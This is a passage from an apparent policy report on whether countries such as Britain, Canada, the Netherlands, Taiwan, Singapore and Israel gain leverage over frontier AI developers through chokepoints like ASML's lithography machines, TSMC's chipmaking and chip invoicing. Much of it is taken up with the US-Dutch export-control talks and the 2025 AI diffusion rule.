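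The best-known evidence on where graduates go is older still. In *Reversing the Brain Drain* (2018), Spicer, Olmstead and Goodman used LinkedIn profiles to trace people who graduated in 2015 and 2016 from three leading universities, Toronto, Waterloo and British Columbia. About a quarter of the science and technology graduates were working abroad, compared with about two-thirds of the software engineers, so the most mobile graduates were the ones an AI laboratory would most want to hire. These people left before the current AI boom, and the study could not show how many later came back.

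Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, develops general-purpose models and has much of its backing in Canada. Britain has no comparable home-based developer. Chatham House lists Cohere and France's Mistral as laboratories with substantial support from their governments. In August 2025, investors including Canadian funds and the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD valued Cohere at $6.8 billion. A month later, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, about 27 times as much. Cohere also trains its models with less computing power than frontier developers use, as Schwab and colleagues' threshold implies.

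Canada could regulate Cohere more easily than Britain could regulate Gemini, though Cohere's models are less dangerous. Doing so might produce a useful example of good testing rules, but it would give Canada little bargaining power, since customers who lost access to Cohere could switch to a stronger American model.

### Israel's design centres and Singapore's trade

Israel's best-known contribution to AI computing is chip design, and American companies own much of it. In 2015, Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, which later designed Amazon's Trainium chips for training AI models. In 2020, Nvidia bought Mellanox, which made the networking equipment that connects thousands of chips into one system, and in late 2024 it bought Run:ai, whose software shares chips among different jobs. Successful Israeli start-ups often become part of American companies. By late 2025, Nvidia employed around 5,000 people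 in Israel and was planning a campus for up to 10,000.

Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, opened offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv in 2024. The Tel Aviv office links Israel to a developer with frontier ambitions, but most of Israel's importance to existing frontier models comes from hardware. An Israeli engineer who designs a networking chip has no say in how a San Francisco laboratory tests the model it trains with that chip.

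Singapore accounts for around 10% of all chip production, according to *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025). Pax Silica is an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, which Britain and Israel also signed. The 10% figure covers chips of every kind, including those in cars and phones. The leading-edge processors that train frontier models are made elsewhere, so Singapore has far less power over AI than it would if it made 10% of those processors.

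Nvidia's annual report for the year ending January 2025 attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore, based on where it billed customers. Goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of revenue, because many customers have their invoices sent there and their chips sent elsewhere. Singapore can inspect the companies that pay those invoices, which could help it find smugglers, but most of the chips never enter the country.

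Singapore also had more than 70 data centres in 2024, according to its government, with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity for all kinds of computing. Ang reports billions of dollars of investment from companies such as Amazon and Google. OpenAI chose Singapore for its Asia-Pacific hub in 2024, and Google DeepMind announced a research laboratory there in late 2025. Companies chose Singapore for its good government and good connections, and it could damage both by using these sites as leverage.

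### The assets compared

The replacement times below are rough judgements of how long it would be before a leading power or its companies could manage without the asset, even if the result was somewhat worse. They are based on how long companies have taken to build a factory or move a team.

| Asset | Share or size | Who owns or employs it | Nearest substitute | Years to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
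| UK: DeepMind staff | About 2,000 people, 2026 | Alphabet | Google's teams in California | 1–3 |
| UK: AI computing | 4% of world capacity hosted, 0.1% controlled, 2026 | Mostly foreign cloud companies | Data centres in other countries | 1–2 |
| Taiwan: advanced chips | 69% of capacity, 2022 (history); TSMC had 70% of contract revenue, 2025 | TSMC, whose shareholders are mostly foreign | TSMC in Arizona; Samsung | 5–10 |
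| Canada: AI researchers | A tenth of "top-tier" researchers, 2024 (history) | Universities and companies, many foreign | Researchers in the US and Europe | 1–5 |
| Canada: Cohere | Valued at $6.8 billion, 2025 | Canadian and foreign investors | American and open models | Under 1 |
| Israel: chip design | About 5,000 Nvidia staff, 2025 | Nvidia, Amazon and others | The same companies' teams elsewhere | 2–4 |
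| Singapore: chip factories | About 10% of all chips, 2025 | Largely foreign companies | Factories elsewhere in Asia | 3–5 |
| Singapore: chip invoicing | 18% of Nvidia's revenue billed, under 2% shipped, 2025 | Nvidia's customers | Another financial centre | Under 1 |

Dylan set three conditions for leverage: the leading power has no easy substitute, it would lose more than the host, and the host can withstand escalation. Taiwan clearly meets the first condition for now. It may meet the second in the short run, since a halt in chip exports would hold up nearly every American AI company at once, but Taiwan would also lose its most important industry. It fails the third because it relies on the United States for its defence.

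DeepMind's staff partly meet the first condition. Google would struggle to replace 2,000 experienced people quickly, though it could persuade some of them to move. On the second, a rupture would probably hurt Britain more than the United States, since any researchers who moved to California would strengthen the American side. Britain's dependence on American cloud services and models also makes escalation dangerous. British computing meets none of the conditions, and the companies that run it could cut Britain off more easily than Britain could use it against them.

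In Canada, neither asset meets the first condition. The government cannot order researchers to stop publishing or to stay in the country, and Cohere's customers have alternatives. Losing either asset would also hurt Canada more than the United States, and Canada's economy is too closely tied to its neighbour's to hold out for long.

Israel comes closer, since losing its design teams could delay a generation of chips or networking equipment. But the engineers work for the companies Israel would be threatening, and the country depends on American military support, so it fails the third condition and probably the second.

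Singapore's factories would take years to replace, but their customers are mostly outside frontier AI, so they meet the first condition only for other industries. Its invoicing business could move elsewhere within months. If Singapore restricted either one, it would lose more than the United States, and as a small trading economy it has little protection against retaliation.

These shares don't measure a government's willingness to act. Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking would be the same whether or not its ministers were willing to stop a shipment over a safety dispute. A high share may even make them more cautious, because they would be risking a valuable industry.

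### How fast people and machines can leave

Chip production takes years to relocate. The Arizona factory took more than four years to go from announcement to production, even though TSMC ran it and the American government supported it heavily. TSMC also needed experienced engineers from Taiwan to get the machines working. The 2024 forecast still put nearly half of the most advanced capacity in Taiwan in 2032. Taiwan's government can therefore track the construction of new factories and estimate how many years of bargaining power remain.

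People can leave much faster. Gemini's leadership moved from London to California in about a year. A researcher who already has permission to work in the United States can move within months, taking knowledge that customs controls cannot stop. One departure may also matter far more than the change in headcount. If DeepMind lost its 20 most important researchers, its staff of 2,000 would fall by 1%, but Google might lose much of its reason to do frontier work in London.

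However, a large community of researchers usually stays in one place longer than any individual member does. OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding in London partly because many skilled researchers already live there, and someone who leaves DeepMind can join either company without leaving the city. Britain may therefore remain important for AI research for decades. That would give it skilled people to hire for its own testing institute, even if its influence over DeepMind kept declining.

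## The Dutch-American talks on chip-making machines, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its chip-making machines to China. The Dutch government was reluctant, and it had legal authority over ASML, which every maker of leading-edge chips relied on. If control of a chokepoint gives a middle power influence over Washington, the Netherlands should have had that influence here. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, seemed to expect it when she said in November 2022 that the United States could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too".

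### ASML's monopoly and its American parts

Lithography machines need light of shorter wavelengths to print finer patterns. The talks concerned immersion DUV machines, which use light of 193 nanometres and can produce chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. ASML's only competitor in these machines is Nikon of Japan. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* puts ASML's share of the DUV market at 95%. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which use light of 13.5 nanometres for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and later.

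EUV machines are very hard to copy. To make the light, a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors must steer it through a vacuum, and only the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors. Dylan cites estimates that the technology cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. Much of the skill is also unwritten, because ASML's engineers, who work in customers' factories, learn some repairs only by doing them. Canon has long tried to stamp patterns onto wafers instead of printing them with light, but it has not found a stamp that lasts.

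ASML owes part of its monopoly to American decisions. After Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue the research. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, so the consortium admitted ASML. ASML then bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography firm with access to the American patents.

ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose, and its largest research base outside Europe is in Connecticut. Europe provided less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026).

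### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The US government can claim authority over a machine built in the Netherlands in two ways. First, a foreign product falls under American export law if controlled American parts and software make up more than a certain share of its value, normally 25% for goods going to China. The US government can lower this threshold, known as *de minimis*, to zero for a particular product, so that a single American part is enough.

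The other way, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how the product was made. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains, it covers foreign goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The rule dates from 1959, according to the law-journal comment *Out of Control*. The US Commerce Department applies it only to the particular goods, destinations or buyers named in each version.

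ASML would have to ask the Commerce Department for a licence before shipping a machine from its Dutch factory to China. The department could enforce this without a Dutch court, because ASML has American factories and staff, trades on the Nasdaq, and cannot build its machines without American parts.

An exception to the zero threshold mattered a great deal in the talks. The United States gives up its claim if the exporting country requires a licence for the same machine. An ally can therefore regain control of its exports by copying the American rule. Its own officials then decide each application with some discretion, though the United States will watch how they use it.

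### The sequence of controls

The Dutch had given way once before. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* recounts that American officials began lobbying them in 2018 to stop EUV exports to China. The following year, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, the Dutch government withdrew the export licence. The legal decision was made by the Netherlands, although writers often call it an American ban.

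On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of eleven types of American equipment for making advanced chips, and then asked its allies to do the same. President Biden raised immersion DUV machines with Rutte in January 2023. Later that month, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch that neither government published. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* noted that parts of it might never become public, because Dutch officials could, for example, start refusing most export licence applications for a certain machine without changing any written rule.

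Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls to parliament in March 2023. The government published them on 30 June, and they took effect on 1 September. They required a licence to export immersion machines that could line up each new chip layer with the one below to within 1.5 nanometres. This covered ASML's three best immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) gives national security as the reason, describes the measure as "country-neutral", and mentions neither China nor the United States.

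The government also gave ASML licences to keep shipping these machines for the rest of the year, and Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of immersion DUV sales rose from 26% to 45%. In the third quarter of 2023, China accounted for 46% of the company's sales, according to ThePrint (2024).

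The United States responded in October 2023 by applying the zero threshold to less precise immersion machines, those accurate to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), took effect on 17 November. ASML now needed an American licence to sell its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines to factories in China that made advanced chips.

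On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for 2023 shipments of its 2050i and 2100i machines. They cost €80 million to €90 million each, and DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the government acted under American pressure. The licence had almost run out, so the decision affected only a few customers.

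That April, the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese firms already owned, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). These machines need regular maintenance, and ASML has the tools and knowledge to do it. The Dutch resisted. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued for continuing on security grounds, because without service visits the company would no longer know where its machines were or what their owners were doing with them.

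In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own licence requirement to the 1970i and 1980i. The United States then dropped its claim to control exports of these machines, and ASML applied to the Dutch government for licences instead. The Netherlands had regained authority over its own exports by adopting the policy that the United States had already imposed. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML described the new requirement as "a technical change" and said it expected no effect on its finances.

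The United States issued its last rules of the period in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American authority to foreign chip-making equipment that contains even one chip made with American technology. Modern machines contain many such chips, so a manufacturer could remove every American part and still need a licence. The rules exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but covered ASML machines re-exported from another country.

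### What former officials remembered

Dylan, who led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute before going to Harvard, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials who had worked on the talks. He asked them whether the Netherlands would have imposed its DUV controls on the same timetable without American pressure, and coded their answers. He also searched the transcripts for sources of Dutch leverage and for reasons the United States had not used the foreign direct product rule sooner, and recorded each reason that came up at least once.

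The interviews supported the view that the Dutch acted because of American pressure. This is plausible because acting was costly for the Dutch. China accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, and the company spent €16 billion on suppliers that year, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

No former American official gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. The officials said they could easily have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They said they held back mainly because Biden had promised to repair alliances and preferred to persuade allies. Some also worried that foreign companies would "design out" American parts to escape American law. Several thought in hindsight that they should have moved faster.

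This is the most direct evidence available on whether a chokepoint changed American decisions, but it has serious gaps. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a preview of a longer paper, does not give the number of interviewees in total or from each country. If only four Americans took part, their silence about retaliation means much less than if twenty did. The paper also counts any reason that came up once, which gives a passing remark the same weight as the main motive. Officials who now wish they had been tougher may have forgotten what worried them at the time.

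Documents from the period support at least one of their reasons. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered 43 sets of public comments on its earlier controls. Many commenters had warned about designing out, and the bureau replied that it had adjusted the controls to reduce the problem. So American officials did worry about how foreign companies would respond. They feared a gradual loss of business and legal reach, which could happen without any threat from the Dutch government.

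The alliance also gave the Netherlands leverage, because the United States expected to lose voluntary cooperation if it used coercion. But the Netherlands would have had some of this leverage without ASML. Interviewees also credited the Dutch with a small, technically strong team, close contact with the company, and a prime minister who took a personal interest. Other host countries could build a similar team fairly cheaply.

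### How much the Dutch changed

One argument for Dutch influence is that the controls took effect slowly. The two governments made their deal in January 2023, but the controls began in September and ASML kept shipping until about the end of the year. Dylan replies that the governments had agreed the whole timetable in advance, and that the Dutch revoked the licences soon after the Americans found out about them. These replies don't fit together perfectly, because the shipments should not have surprised the Americans if they had agreed to everything. Perhaps the two governments had settled the dates but not the number of machines. One former American official said that the commitment was somehow "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced".

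The size of the sales surprised the Dutch government as well, which suggests that ASML benefited from the delay more than its government had planned. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML denies that it knowingly broke an agreement with any government. Whoever was at fault, a government is in a poor position to bargain with its leading company's sales if it does not know what the company is selling.

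The United States also restricted its own companies first. The October 2022 rules hurt American equipment makers, especially Lam Research, and addressed a Dutch complaint that American tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls, said publicly that allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game" and called the rules a down payment. Dylan counters that the United States would not have adopted the rules unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. The United States probably had both motives. Estevez was trying to persuade allies at the time, so he had reason to present a measure his government wanted anyway as a favour to them. Dutch wishes may have affected the timing and the choice of tools, but the evidence does not show that the United States gave up anything it wanted to keep.

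The zero threshold may have been useful to the Dutch, as some believe, because they could tell China that the Americans had forced them, but that is not evidence that the Dutch influenced the rule. The excuse also did not protect them from criticism, since the Chinese foreign ministry complained to the Netherlands when the licence revocation became public. The Dutch took the licensing back ten months later, which they would hardly have done if they had valued the excuse highly.

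The servicing dispute is better evidence of influence, although Dylan's account does not cover it. In April 2024 the Americans asked for a halt to ASML's servicing of the machines it had sold in China, and in November 2026 Congress was still debating a bill to ban it. By then the Dutch had resisted at least part of a clear American demand for more than two and a half years. They may have managed this only because neither American administration forced them to comply, but they still preserved servicing work that was valuable to ASML.

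Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue more generally that the Dutch have leverage if the United States needs their consent to keep lithography machines out of China. Casteels finds the reasoning sound but replies that the United States can use the foreign direct product rule instead of getting Dutch consent, while the Netherlands has few substitutes for American parts and customers.

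Hosting ASML may even have made the Netherlands easier to pressure. guywj points out in *The Limits of Leverage* that most export decisions about the company came from American pressure, which a country without such a company would never have faced. In a Leiden University thesis, also based on policy documents and interviews with officials, van Veen proposes that a critical company adds to a small state's own power but reduces the power it can gain by working with others.

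### What the case can say about safety

Researchers call ASML a "most likely" case, meaning that if the best chokepoint gives no leverage, weaker ones should not either. This reasoning is strong for countries whose asset, like ASML's machines, depends on American technology, as most parts of the AI supply chain do. It is weaker for assets that US law cannot reach, such as a government's authority over a data centre on its territory.

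The Dutch were also resisting an American demand. They wanted to keep selling machines to China, and they never threatened to withhold machines from the chipmakers that supply American companies. The talks therefore tested only whether controlling a chokepoint helps a country resist a demand, but a host country that wants safer AI would have to make one.

The dispute was about China's ability to make chips, and no one in the talks asked for anything related to the safety of AI models. ASML and the Dutch government were mostly on the same side in 2023 because both wanted to protect the company's sales. A demand for AI safety that put those sales at risk would probably have divided them. ASML doesn't sell to AI developers, so a condition on a lithography machine would have to pass through chipmakers and chip designers before it affected how anyone tested a model.

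### American demands in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration's attachment to alliances explains much of its restraint, so it is useful to compare its successor's behaviour. Before the next big dispute over ASML, the Dutch learned how much harm a quarrel with China could do. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, to stop it from moving operations to China. The Chinese government then blocked Nexperia's exports from China, which badly disrupted European and Japanese carmakers.

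In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chip-making machines in China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would also ban all exports of immersion DUV machines to China (van Gerven 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It is similar to the 2023 rule but adds a deadline and gives American officials less room to be lenient.

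In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. The company replied that it knew the location of all 340 it had made and that none was in China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that the United States had given ASML no evidence for the claim.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington that month to lobby Lutnick and Congress against the bill. On the same visit, the Netherlands joined the American-led Pax Silica agreement. Sjoerdsma objected most to applying American law to Dutch companies. His government also considered the American position contradictory, because the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 AI chips, which only the far more advanced EUV machines can produce.

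The Dutch have since become blunter. On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, the Dutch government would ask the United States not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

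So far the pattern from the Biden years has mostly held. The United States makes a demand and threatens to apply its own law, and the Dutch respond by lobbying and stalling. The talk of European countermeasures goes further than anything in Dylan's account of the earlier negotiations, and such measures would spread the burden of retaliation over more countries. But no one has said publicly that they would include holding back ASML's machines.

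ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and demand for AI chips pushed its third-quarter sales to a record €11.7 billion. Losing China would hurt the company less than it would have in 2023, which makes the American demand easier to accept. The same shift makes ASML rely more on the chipmakers that supply American AI companies, and it would lose those customers if the Dutch ever threatened to withhold its machines.

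The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress expects to take up in December. If it becomes law that month, the Commerce Department will apply its own rules unless the Dutch match the American ones by about May 2027.

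## Taiwan, Singapore and Israel under chip export controls

The Dutch dispute was about what one company could sell to China. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have dealt with wider American demands, covering where their companies build factories, whom those companies supply and how many AI chips each country may buy. In early 2025, one American rule set terms for all three countries.

### The January 2025 rule on AI chips

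On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Earlier controls had required licences for advanced AI chips going to China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule extended the requirement worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including the UK, Canada, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could keep buying with few limits. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Israel and Singapore fell into the middle group, with more than a hundred other countries.

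Each country in the middle group had an allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, scores about 15,800, so the allowance came to roughly 50,000 H100s. xAI, an American developer, already had twice that many in a single data centre in Memphis. Running at 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s could reach California's legal threshold for a frontier model, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in about two months. The limit would therefore have allowed Israel and Singapore to train a powerful model, though not to host the very largest data centres.

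Approved companies could build beyond a middle-group country's allowance, though a company from a favoured country could place no more than 7% of its AI computing in any one middle-group country. A government could also double its allowance by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

The rule bore directly on safety because it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. Data-centre operators that wanted special approval also had to meet standards for cyber, physical and staff security. If safety leverage includes changing how developers secure their models, it was the United States that tried to use it, by offering chips in exchange for better security in other countries.

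Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department objected to the rule's burden on American companies and its damage to relations with the dozens of countries it had put in a second tier. The resentment of countries like Israel and Singapore may therefore have influenced the decision. Nvidia had also campaigned loudly against the rule, and its interest in selling chips worldwide made it a useful ally for countries that wanted to buy them.

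### Taiwan's silicon shield

The United States doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, yet it put Taiwan in the favoured group and left out Israel, a close military partner. The bureau said in general terms that the favoured countries had measures to keep chips from being diverted. Rationing chips to Taiwan would also have been awkward, because the chips are made there.

Many Taiwanese hope that their chip industry will protect them from a Chinese attack. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" for this idea in a 2001 book. The argument is that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan because its own industries need Taiwanese chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because American industries need them too.

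Both parts of Taiwan's chip shield have weakened, at least for AI. American controls now stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI processors for Chinese customers, so China would lose less than before if the factories stopped. The United States still depends heavily on Taiwan, but that dependence also gives it a reason to move production somewhere safer. In 2024 Donald Trump complained that Taiwan had taken America's chip business and said it should pay for its defence. Taiwan's chip industry is supposed to make the United States more willing to defend it, but in Trump's case it seems to have caused resentment as well.

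Nobody can properly test the argument that Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese invasion. China has not invaded, but it might have held back for many reasons unrelated to chips, such as the difficulty of landing an army on the island.

Taiwan's government tries to preserve the shield by keeping the newest production at home. In April 2025 the legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to give the government more power to block investments abroad that would harm national security. Ministers then spoke of an "N-1" principle, under which factories abroad would stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. By November, officials were describing "N-2", a gap of two generations. If TSMC made 1.4-nanometre chips at home, it could make nothing newer than 1.6-nanometre chips abroad.

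This rule is close to what TSMC already planned to do. The company began producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and expects to start on 1.4-nanometre chips there in 2028, around the time its Arizona factories should be moving to 2 nanometres. It introduces each new process in Taiwan because its research engineers work there. The 2025 amendment caps fines at about NT$10 million (US$300,000), a trivial sum for TSMC. The government's main leverage is its power to refuse approval, which will remain untested until TSMC wants to move technology abroad faster than the rule allows.

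### Huawei, SMIC and South Africa

Taiwan has used its own export controls to help the United States. In June 2025, its trade authority began requiring Taiwanese companies to get a licence before exporting to 601 more organisations from China, Russia, Iran and other countries. These included Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

The United States had listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of the foreign direct product rule. But in October 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a TSMC chip, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. TSMC risked a very large American fine. By putting Huawei on its own list, Taiwan gave its officials a legal basis for stopping such orders and showed the United States that it could police its industry. Taiwan didn't publicly ask for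 anything in return.

A dispute with South Africa three months later is more revealing because this time Taiwan made the threat. South Africa had been downgrading Taiwan's representative office and pressing it to leave Pretoria, the capital. On 23 September 2025, Taiwan announced that exports of 47 chip-related products to South Africa would need prior approval, starting in 60 days. Two days later it suspended the measure, saying South Africa had asked for talks.

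South Africa bought few of Taiwan's chips and could do it little economic harm, so Taiwan risked almost nothing by threatening to cut it off. South Africa offered to talk within two days but did not reverse its decision on the office. The threat may also have worried bigger customers, who would rather not depend on a supplier that cuts off buyers in diplomatic quarrels. Taiwan used its chips as leverage to defend its diplomatic status, and a government that has to do that will probably not use its leverage on the testing of AI models.

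### What Taiwan traded for lower tariffs

In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Lutnick, proposed that half of the chips Americans need be made in America. Taiwan's vice premier and chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, said Taiwan would not agree to such a split.

Under a deal reached on 15 January 2026, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies were to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, including $100 billion that TSMC had already promised, and Taiwan's government was to guarantee another $250 billion in credit for suppliers. An agreement signed in February added cuts in Taiwan's own tariffs and large purchases of American energy and aircraft.

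The terms for chips tie duty-free imports to the capacity that Taiwanese companies build in the United States. Section 232, a national-security law, lets the United States put heavy duties on imported chips. A Taiwanese company that is building an American factory may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying those duties. Once the factory is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company whose American plant makes 10,000 wafers a month could then import 15,000 more from Taiwan duty-free.

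To supply all its American customers under the quota, a company would have to make 40% of their wafers in the United States. Lutnick also said that he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America, and he threatened 100% tariffs on companies that stayed away. Cheng replied that this was impossible. She may be right about the supply chain as a whole, since the quota covers only chips for American customers, but it still rewards Taiwanese companies for every wafer they make in Arizona.

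In return, Taiwan got the same 15% tariff rate as Japan and South Korea, which have far less control over the supply of AI processors. Its chips may have earned it the generous quota, and they were certainly why Lutnick was so interested in Taiwan. The published terms contain no promise to defend the island. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, which removed the legal basis for the 15% rate. The part of the deal covering chip duties stayed in force because those duties rest on a different law.

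The new factories will give the United States a better alternative to chips made in Taiwan, so Taiwan is giving up some future bargaining power in exchange for tariff relief now. That might be reasonable if Taiwan expects the United States to build the capacity even without its help. TSMC also keeps its customers, and its American plants will need Taiwanese engineers and research for years.

### Taiwan's absence from AI forums

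Taiwan would struggle to find an international forum in which to raise AI safety. The People's Republic of China has held the Chinese seat at the United Nations since 1971, and most states avoid treating Taiwan as a country. Taiwan is therefore outside the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. It was not among the 28 countries at Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023, and it does not belong to the international network of government testing institutes, although it has had its own centre for evaluating AI products since December 2023.

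Taiwan has a seat in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), which admits "economies" rather than states. At the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, where leaders discussed AI, the founder of the computer company Acer represented Taiwan's president. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026) reports that scholars worry the big powers could still settle matters affecting Taiwan without it.

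Taiwan has begun to set up its own forums. *A table, not a seat* (Huljak, 2026) describes the disaster-management alliance Taiwan launched in September, which President Lai Ching-te called its first such intergovernmental organisation in 55 years. Taiwan could try the same with AI testing, but a forum on AI safety would have little effect if the main developers' home governments did not attend. Working through companies is more practical, since TSMC deals with Nvidia, Google and Amazon every day without needing diplomatic recognition.

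### Singapore and the diverted servers

The United States wanted Singapore to police shipments of banned chips to China. By early 2025, American officials were asking whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained such chips through Singapore, where Nvidia billed far more sales than it delivered. In late January, the leaders of the House of Representatives' committee on China suggested strict licensing of chip exports to countries like Singapore unless they cracked down on shipments to China.

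On 27 February, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, told reporters that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. At a hearing in March, prosecutors valued the transactions at about $390 million.

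Shanmugam said the police had acted on an anonymous tip and opened their own investigation, though the timing makes it look as if Singapore gave in to American pressure. Both may be true, since a government that expects American restrictions has good reason to take a tip seriously.

Prosecutors charged the men with deceiving their suppliers, which is a crime in Singapore whoever makes the chips, rather than with breaking American export law. Singapore's ministers have said that the country has no duty to enforce other governments' unilateral export controls, but that it will not let companies use deception on its territory to get round them. This approach lets Singapore help the United States while telling Chinese companies, which also do a lot of business there, that it applies only its own law.

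Singapore's customs officers can check permits for goods listed under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, even when the goods are only passing through. Closer checks at the port would miss chips that are billed to Singapore but shipped elsewhere. To trace those chips, investigators need company accounts and help from the countries where the servers end up. Malaysia moved towards providing such help in July 2025, when it began to require permits for exports and transfers of American AI chips, with 30 days' notice.

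That October, after the three arrests, the New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and Singapore's police said they were looking into the company as well.

Singapore can bargain with its cooperation, because American investigators cannot search an office or arrest anyone there. But if it refused to help, the United States could impose licensing rules that would hurt its data centres, so Singapore cannot demand much in return. So far it has avoided a special licensing regime, and American technology companies are still happy to invest there. None of its ministers seems to have linked chip enforcement to the safety of models, although Singapore has a safety institute and would know what to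 ask for.

### Israel's place in the second tier

The United States provides much of Israel's military equipment, and Israel gave way to it in two disputes over technology exports to China long before AI became an issue. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system to China under American pressure, and it later paid China compensation. The second dispute, over drones Israel had sold to China, led to a stricter Israeli law on defence exports in 2007.

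The January 2025 rule posed a different problem for Israel because it restricted the country as a buyer. Under the 2023 controls, most companies in Israel could import advanced AI chips without a licence. Israel belonged to a category of countries that raised concerns about missile technology, but the 2023 rule exempted it as a cooperative partner, while Singapore needed no exemption. The 2025 rule replaced both countries' fairly free access with a quota.

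The quota would not have hurt Israel immediately. Its national supercomputer project, which the cloud company Nebius began running in 2025, uses about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Each of these counts for a little more than two H100s, so the project would have used less than a fifth of Israel's quota. The quota would have mattered more to companies that wanted to build very large data centres in Israel, or to a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence if it wanted to train its largest models in Tel Aviv.

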